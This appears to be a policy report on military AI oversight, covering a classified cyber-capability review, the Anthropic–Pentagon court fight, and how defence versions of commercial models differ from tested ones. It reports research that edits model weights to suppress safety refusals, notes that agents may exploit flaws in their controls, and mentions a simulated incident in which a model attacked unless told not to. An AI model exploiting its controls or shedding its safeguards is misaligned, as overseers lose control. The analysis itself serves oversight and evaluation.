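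DualChem is good evidence that a civilian body can measure chemical knowledge and the weakness of refusals without classified information. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because a score of 67% on ambiguous chemistry does not show whether a novice could make anything lethal. The people best able to judge that probably work in defence laboratories. Scale's independence is also in question, because it makes Defense Llama, a model for military command and targeting. That does not make its benchmark wrong, but the centre has reason to check the results itself.

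### Armed forces and AI researchers

Defence bodies have classified information, secure sites and operational knowledge, but they often lack AI expertise. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report that militaries worldwide worry about having too little of this expertise to keep their doctrine and rules up to date. They conclude that AI researchers must take part at every stage of regulating military AI. One co-author works at the US Army War College, so this view comes partly from within a defence institution.

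Their argument starts from the early efforts to write rules, which defence officials led with little scientific advice. The definitions these officials considered often depended on extremes such as "full autonomy". One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations with no human involvement. A rule based on that definition would cover hardly any of the weapons already in use.

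Testing procedures have a similar defect, because engineers designed them for conventional weapons. An army might train a targeting system on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each test. The adjustments can fit the system so closely to European conditions that it gets worse in the tropics, despite its earlier training. Nobody would notice until the army fought there, because the model's reasoning is partly opaque. A machine-learning researcher would expect this failure, but an officer used to testing missiles might not.

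Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore define the systems that need extra oversight by how they behave. A system would qualify if it both could not work without machine learning that brings risks of this kind and contributed to a decision about lethal force. A program that only recommends targets to a commander would therefore qualify.

The case for including researchers is convincing for weapons, where the failures are technical and the current rules overlook them. It applies less well to dangerous capability in general models. Someone can know why an image classifier fails in the tropics without knowing whether Heron can help make a nerve agent. Researchers also have their own interest in the matter, which the paper states openly. They fear that officials who do not understand the technology will restrict civilian research as a precaution. Most researchers also know little about battlefields,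 so the argument supports joint teams better than it supports giving the job to either profession alone.

CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA have already worked jointly, issuing voluntary practices in October 2026 on incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the text draws on CAISSI's experience of secure testing of frontier models. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies distinguished these events from ordinary cyber incidents because the AI system is the source of the trouble, not the target. The agencies also tell operators to expect AI agents to find and exploit flaws in the controls. A defence agency working alone might well have reached the same advice, but it would have had less experience of testing these models.

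### How Executive Order 14409 works

The United States has gone furthest in putting a defence agency in charge of testing civilian models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to build both a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers.

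Suppose Heron's developer is about to finish a much stronger version. Under the order, the process would run as follows:

1. The developer may ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber abilities with the classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether it reaches the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
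3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include the bank, if the aim is to let important companies repair their software first.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The developer can decline at any step. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. The order also provides for protecting the developer's secrets and intellectual property.

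This is a capability trigger with no defence exemption, so the designation does not depend on who the first customer is. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the order could mark a move away from the compute thresholds the government used to rely on. That would improve accuracy, but developers would have to rely on the government to say whether a model passes a secret threshold, whereas anyone can calculate Egret's training compute.

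Thirty days is probably enough to run an existing test but too short to build a new one, judging by AISI's five months on Zero Energy. The Congressional Research Service lists the length of the review as a possible gap, along with narrow criteria and the chance that a major developer stays out. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems gives spies a reason to attack those systems.

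The NSA director makes the designation, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies to consult. CNA reports that CAISI has a role in the testing framework, but this civilian centre, which has done dozens of evaluations, does not have the final say on whether a model is dangerous enough to review.

### The framework and the lawsuit

The government met its deadline for the AI framework at the start of August but did not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the White House would not release the rest of the framework either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

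The nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. In a proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to make them finish their search by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get them, without legislation authorising it to do so.

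The two sides narrowed the request in September, but the government did not then release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the refusal as coming despite an agreement with the group. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

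| Record | Length | Dated | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged advice |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

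The index may reveal more than the government intended. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not confirm that any developer had given his agency access to an unreleased model. The 28 messages show that officials were by then already clearing partners for early access to a covered model, and that they had started five weeks before they finished the framework. So the voluntary scheme, or something like it, is operating. The index does not show which companies take part or what they are expected to do under the framework.

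The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the August account, because that exemption in the Freedom of Information Act protects only properly classified material and the White House had reportedly treated the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or part of it may quote the secret threshold. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the grounds.

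Protect Democracy's claim that the scheme has no legal basis is probably overstated, because agencies can usually accept voluntary help within their existing missions. The claim would be much stronger if refusal had consequences. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, with some justification. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Section 3(c) would not have prevented that, since it only says that section 3 creates no licensing power and does not limit the government's other powers. After that episode, a developer may not feel entirely free to decline a review.

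### One agency as examiner and customer

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most direct criticism of the order. The NSA director leads in setting the standard for a covered model and then decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research centres while leaving the final decision to cleared agencies.

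If the benchmark misses a dangerous model, nobody reviews the model and nobody outside learns that the benchmark failed. Defenders could reply that designation has mild effects, since it leads only to a request for access and the director must first consult several other officials. That is a fair answer to a company worried about wrongful designation, but it does not address missed models.

The NSA's own interests make this harder to dismiss. It protects sensitive American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown flaws would help with both jobs. Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He was referring partly to the testing scheme and partly to obtaining better tools, and the access could include running a model inside a government-controlled environment. A presidential memorandum issued three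 days after the order directs defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some of the agency's units lost access to a leading model in June.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has let its own interests influence a designation. The worry is that an agency in its position could learn of a dangerous ability, find it useful, and have no duty to tell anyone who might want the model held back. The same would be true of an army that tested the models it bought.

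Some of the secrecy has a good technical justification. Once a test is public, models can learn its answers in training, and the test soon stops measuring anything. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for this reason, and Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's July platform also grades models on exclusive data. This risk justifies keeping the questions secret. It might also justify keeping the exact threshold secret, because a developer could otherwise aim just below it. It does not justify secrecy about the rules of the scheme, such as what a company agrees to or how officials choose the partners. A cleared outsider could also check the questions without making them public.

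The scheme is also limited in scope. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that gave real help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model. ExecutiveGov reports that the White House also told developers in August that the scheme would exclude models released with public weights. For chemical and biological risks, the main federal initiative is the accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the signatories promised internal controls covering those fields, a team to run them and an outside auditor. The auditor would work for the developer, and the accord is voluntary too.

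The scheme has become little more open since. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said that recent AI discoveries affect the security of some cryptography in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies reached this view with the companies involved and did not name the affected systems. Withholding the names is defensible, since publishing them might have helped attackers, but it means that every bank that uses cryptography has to take the conclusion on trust.

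The next day, officials met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Congress may do more. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records promises from incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies and their ties with the White House. The exemptions the government used against Protect Democracy do not apply to Congress, so a committee could subpoena the seven-page framework and read it in closed session. The White House could still claim executive privilege.

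## Who has the authority to limit defence uses

The right to decide how an army uses a model does not depend on knowing the model well. Even if a civilian institute were an excellent judge of what models can do, someone would still have to show that anyone outside the defence ministry has the authority to limit military use. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) fought over a version of this question in two courts.

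### Elected governments, regulators and vetoes

The case for exempting defence starts from accountability. War puts a whole country at risk, so voters should be able to remove the people who direct it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war. He contends that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

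That is hard to dispute, but it supports giving authority to legislatures at least as much as to generals. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. If Congress banned weapons that kill without a human decision, the Pentagon could not complain that the ban was undemocratic. Accountability also depends on voters learning what an army does, and much of what it does with AI is secret. An army that judges its own conduct in secret has obvious reasons to be lenient, and many of the people its mistakes harm are foreigners who cannot vote. So the premise is an argument against limits set by companies, or by regulators acting on their own initiative, but not against limits set by law.

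Supporters of exemption add that market regulators have no mandate over war. These regulators deal with defective products and unfair dealing, and nobody has asked them to weigh a soldier's life against a model's error rate. In the EU this argument has a treaty basis, since Article 4(2) reserves national security to the member states. It is also a good argument against letting California's Attorney General supervise the Pentagon. It is weaker at national level, because legislatures set regulators' mandates and can change them. A parliament could give the job to a civilian regulator, or create an independent overseer who has security clearances and reports to parliament. Congress already attaches conditions to some defence decisions about suppliers, as the Anthropic case shows. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also mentions a Senate bill on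 incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

One practical worry is that an outsider with a veto could block an operation in the middle of a battle or take a week to answer. This is a serious objection to requiring someone outside the chain of command to approve each operation. A duty to assess a model before delivery requires no such approval, and the Pentagon already accepts delays for testing before use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Anthropic's model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

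A law can let the assessor block delivery without giving it a final veto if a minister can overrule the assessor in writing. However, a minister in a hurry could overrule the assessor every time.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these two bans. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or block prohibited uses technically, so it relied on the department to comply, much as Heron's developer would on a classified network. The bans did not seem to worry officials at first. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting,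 and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

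The department's position was that the law should limit military use and suppliers should add no limits of their own, which fits the accountability argument well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had different reasons for each refusal. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That is a claim about what the product can reliably do, which its maker is well placed to judge. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The second argument is about what the law should be, on which a company has no special authority. It can decline to sell for purposes it objects to, but only a legislature can close the gap in the law for every supplier.

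A supplier can veto a use only if nobody else can provide the product. Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations, but he had told the company that the department had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one.

The department had a better argument about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the bans. This would involve a company in an operation while it was under way. A flat ban would interfere less, because a commander could plan around it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei maintained the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational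 decision-making". That description is accurate for the bans, but it does not fit a system in which officials phone the company for exceptions.

### From the ultimatum to the blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government has historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq (2026). He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

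The government then went further than changing supplier. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. If the same happened to Heron's developer, and the bank that uses Heron for loans also ran accounts for an army base, the bank would have to give up either Heron or its military business, although its loan tool has nothing to do with defence.

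Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices under two separate statutes the next day. In the California case, the department's reasons came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this, because it has no access to the department's copy, which does not change after delivery. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version.

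This is good evidence that a defence department should not be the sole judge of its own decisions. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who holds a different post, wrote it while still negotiating the contract. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here". He later said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganisation, but he did not claim that the regulations had changed. One of the statutes also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's letters to the committees left this out.

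Officials also continued to want the company's products. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was starting to use it. The California court took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. That inference is fair, though a government can want to use a powerful model and still distrust the company that made it.

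### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one of the statutes. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

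| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage of national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | Covert acts by an adversary, not open demands about contract terms | What the supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The department acted over a contract term it considered essential |
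| Notice | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | For Anthropic on four of five claims | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, so it does not apply to a company that states its terms openly. The other statute contains the words "otherwise manipulate". According to The Vanguard USA's account of Anthropic's later petition, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a reading that makes the company's motives irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason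 to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

The majority also relied on restrictions inside the model. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. This is a real difficulty for the department. The two bans existed only in the contract, but Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a refusal during an operation hinders a commander whatever the contract allows. The California record describes one such problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with officials to fix it.

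Even so, the majority's reading is very broad. Developers routinely train commercial language models to refuse some requests, so the law could apply to nearly all of them. Anthropic argues in its petition that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. A secretary would still have to decide that a particular supplier was a risk, but a court would have little left to review.

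The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because the same officials made both designations in the same week. Part of the explanation is that Judge Lin was also reviewing the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and the government conceded that no statute authorised the order. Measures that broad look much more like punishment than a decision to stop buying a product does.

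Neither ruling settles who may limit military AI, and both leave the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. But he was applying a power that Congress gave the secretary, so his reasoning does not stop Congress from setting limits itself. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but chose the designation, so neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without restrictions. Judge Lin did not decide Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, because Anthropic had supported it with only passing references to the law.

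For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still buy it, and a bank with a military contract can still use it for its other business.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

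Some retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. AFPI says it filed the only outside brief for the government.

### When a contract sets the limit

Anthropic's contract was a weak way to limit military AI because it bound only one supplier, which the department could replace. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, and that models from OpenAI and Google were going onto classified networks. The refusal did bring the dispute into public view.

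OpenAI also limits military use of its models. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published on 8 July for its work with the department. OpenAI's contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits closely resemble the bans that Anthropic refused to drop, and the third goes beyond them.

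It is unclear how these terms fit with Hegseth's order that every AI contract allow any lawful use. The Pentagon may think they only repeat limits that the law or its own policy already sets, in which case it gives up nothing by accepting them. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in the agreement that OpenAI announced in February "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. But OpenAI may find it as hard as Anthropic did to check whether the department respects the terms.

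OpenAI differs more clearly from Anthropic on who should decide. It says the role of companies is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. This is sound as a view about legitimacy. A statute would bind every supplier and outlast any one contract, and voters could hold the legislators who passed it to account.

The companies' positions are closer than they appear from the lawsuits, because Amodei also accepts that the military makes military decisions, and he has called for regulation of all US frontier developers. Until a legislature acts, though, a company that thinks a use is unsafe can only refuse it or go along with it, and a company that calls for a law while it keeps selling gives up little.

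### A defence official and civilian AI policy

Defence officials take part in civilian AI policy, even though supporters of exemption want market regulators to stay out of defence. On 4 October President Trump announced the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force, also known as the Super Intelligence Task Force. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists four leaders, two of whom hold defence or intelligence posts: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The other two are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

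The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

Michael and Kupor are both vice chairs. On 4 November Michael promised that within two weeks the force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him saying that he wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and warning that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation "that could kill the industry". He was talking about civilian rules, but the members of Congress he hoped to forestall are elected, and the case for a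 defence exemption rests on leaving such decisions to elected people.

There are good reasons to have a defence official on the task force. According to Kupor in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, it is considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, and the Pentagon has experience testing models, which the Federal Trade Commission lacks. But Michael also negotiated with Anthropic and called it hostile in an official memo, and he now helps shape policy for Anthropic and its competitors. A developer thinking of refusing a military use has to consider that the official it negotiates with also has a say over its civilian business.

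## Defence versions of commercial models and what civilian safety tests still show

By the time an army uses a commercial model, the developer or the customer has usually changed the model or the terms of its use. The contract may allow more uses, a filter may be off, or the model may have had extra training and moved to a network its developer cannot see. A civilian safety report describes the model before these changes, so someone has to work out which of its findings still apply.

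### What developers supply

Anthropic makes a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for this market. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says they "refuse less" when handling classified information and are better with defence documents, languages that matter to national security and cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that only agencies working in classified environments, including top-secret ones, can use them. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to the company's general usage policy for selected agencies, and its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) confirms that government contracts may still tailor the restrictions.

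Most Pentagon staff use these models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that 1.3 million of them had used by May 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that OpenAI's February agreement to supply the platform lifted many of the usual restrictions on use but kept some safeguards. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the end of August.

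On 1 May, the department announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection AI. Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, quotes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". TechSpot adds Oracle to the list and notes that Reflection had not yet released a model. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that, according to the newer suppliers, getting onto secret and top-secret networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or more. If the department has shortened its own tests to do this, it relies more on the tests developers have already done.

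By September the department was also deploying "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That phrase could cover anything from new instructions to extensive retraining, which differ greatly in how they affect whether earlier test results still apply.

### Who controls the safeguards

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company runs the filters itself from the cloud and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. The company does not supply models with the guardrails off or without safety training, and it does not put models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone or a soldier's laptop.

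Google reportedly accepted looser terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request. 9to5Google quotes a clause that denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. According to PYMNTS, the contract also says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This wording states the parties' intent but does not require any particular filter to stay on.

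OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its own deal as the safest, and it does not name the other labs it says have reduced their guardrails. Still, if its system works as described, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic, which could not see the department's prompts. A filter can detect that someone asked a model to rank the vehicles in a set of photographs, but not whether an officer checked the ranking before a strike.

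The promise about edge devices covers only the models in the agreement. EdgeRunner AI, a defence company, took gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released to the public, and trained it further for military work. The resulting model, described in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), runs on the user's own device, so soldiers can carry it with them. OpenAI has no control over this model, although it keeps tight control over those in the agreement.

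Other open-weight models raise the same issue. Customers can inspect and modify Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to TechSpot. Australia's defence department relies on the country's signals intelligence agency for access to frontier models. But the department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told a parliamentary committee that a good open-weight model with an excellent "harness" gives "a tremendous outcome", iTnews reported. A harness is the software that connects a model to an organisation's data and systems. If a department builds its own defence version this way, no supplier monitors how staff use it.

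### Which version the tests covered

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report released with a new model. A card for the commercial model does not automatically cover the defence version. Anthropic says that Claude Gov itself went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, which is a stronger claim than saying that the commercial model passed. But the announcement gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether reducing refusals affected anything else. To rely on a card, a buyer needs to know which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what has changed since.

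Without tests of the defence version itself, the buyer has to infer its safety from tests of the original commercial model. This inference is more reliable for some parts of the assessment than for others.

### Capability results as a lower bound

Findings about dangerous abilities carry over best to the defence version. Suppose testers find that Heron, the model in the running example, can break into a small company's network. New contract terms do not change that result, and switching off a filter should not either, because a capability evaluation normally gets around the filters. If the tests left the filters on, the army's copy may be able to do more than the tests showed.

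Tools and documents can also add to what the model can do. The army's contractor might connect Heron to a library of exploits or let it search secret reports while it works. The civilian result then becomes a lower bound, because the system can probably do at least as much as the test showed and perhaps a good deal more. That result is still useful as a warning, but it gives little reassurance that the system lacks a dangerous capability.

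Extra training has a similar effect. *EdgeRunner 20B* claims that the company's small model, a further-trained version of gpt-oss-20b, equals GPT-5, then one of the leading cloud models, on a range of military tasks, including battlefield medicine and vehicle maintenance. The company's military test sets are private. But if its claim is even roughly right, tests of the original gpt-oss-20b would have badly understated what the military version could do.

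Extra training or editing can also make a model worse, so even the lower bound may not hold. The clearest evidence is an attempt to stop a military model from refusing questions.

### What happens to refusals

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested how often models refuse to answer soldiers' questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might refuse as unsafe. The researchers, at EdgeRunner AI, put them to 31 public models and three military ones. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5%. The veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so an army would see lower refusal rates in everyday work.

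| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, the original | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, after military training | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, after editing to suppress refusals | 69.5% | 29.0% |

Military training alone hardly changed the refusals. The researchers then edited the model's weights to suppress them, and the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points. Scores on other military tests fell by 2% on average. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 13%.

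Removing more refusals reduced performance further. One heavily edited version answered 93% of the questions but did 14% worse on military tasks, with losses ranging from 4% on a cyber test to 28% on a test labelled "hr". In answers that heavily edited versions now got wrong, the researchers found that the reasoning was as long as before but mistaken more often, so an officer reading such an answer would have no obvious sign that the model had got worse.

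The editing also reduced refusals outside military subjects. The version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57% of a general set of harmful prompts, compared with 95% for the most lightly edited version. This is partly because the researchers tuned the edit on those general prompts. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to keep any safety behaviour that does not interfere with a mission, but their experiment suggests that removing only the unwanted refusals is hard.

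Ordinary training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, though training on harmful material reduced their safety more. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved much more of them.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training weakens safety by disrupting a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal, and that this also explains why safety can be recovered afterwards. If so, a developer might be able to restore a defence version's safety after retraining it, but would have to test whether the repair had worked.

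An agency that wants its model to "refuse less" faces a problem similar to the one in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). The paper examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to summarise a document marked secret, even though a cleared analyst is entitled to the summary. The paper also cites earlier work in which harmless training examples did more damage when they resembled harmful ones. Military manuals resemble harmful material more than school mathematics does, so one might expect military training to weaken refusals badly.

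EdgeRunner's military training did not have that effect, at least on the veterans' questions. The experiments used different models and tests, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that the effect of retraining cannot be reliably predicted from the subject of the training data.

### Safeguards and their attackers

A safeguard evaluation no longer applies after any retraining, because refusals may weaken or stay unchanged. It also no longer applies if someone changes the filters outside the model. FitzGerald and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank response to 12.8% of the veterans' questions, probably because of such filters, which they presume would be fairly easy to remove for a military customer. A test of the complete commercial product would therefore include protection that the army's copy might not have.

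New usage terms alone do not alter a model's safeguards, but they can change what counts as misuse. If the contract allows offensive cyber operations, the army would consider a refusal to write an exploit a fault.

A defence version also faces different attackers. A public chatbot has to withstand anonymous strangers, but users of a classified network have passed security vetting, so weaker refusals may be reasonable there. The relevant tests would measure what a disloyal analyst, or a thief with a stolen copy, could get out of the model. A civilian report on resistance to public misuse does not directly cover either case.

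### Behaviour under new instructions

Behaviour tests check whether a model does things nobody asked for, such as deceiving its operator or exceeding the limits of its task. The results depend heavily on the model's instructions. In the simulated replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked far less often when the researchers told it not to. A defence contractor writes its own instructions, so a good result from a civilian test may not hold under them.

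How a model behaves may also depend on the permissions a customer sets. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude for Government lets the customer decide which network addresses some of the model's tools can contact. This setting does not cover web searches or connections to other services, which need separate controls. A developer may have tested the model on a closed network and know little about how it behaves on an agency's more open one.

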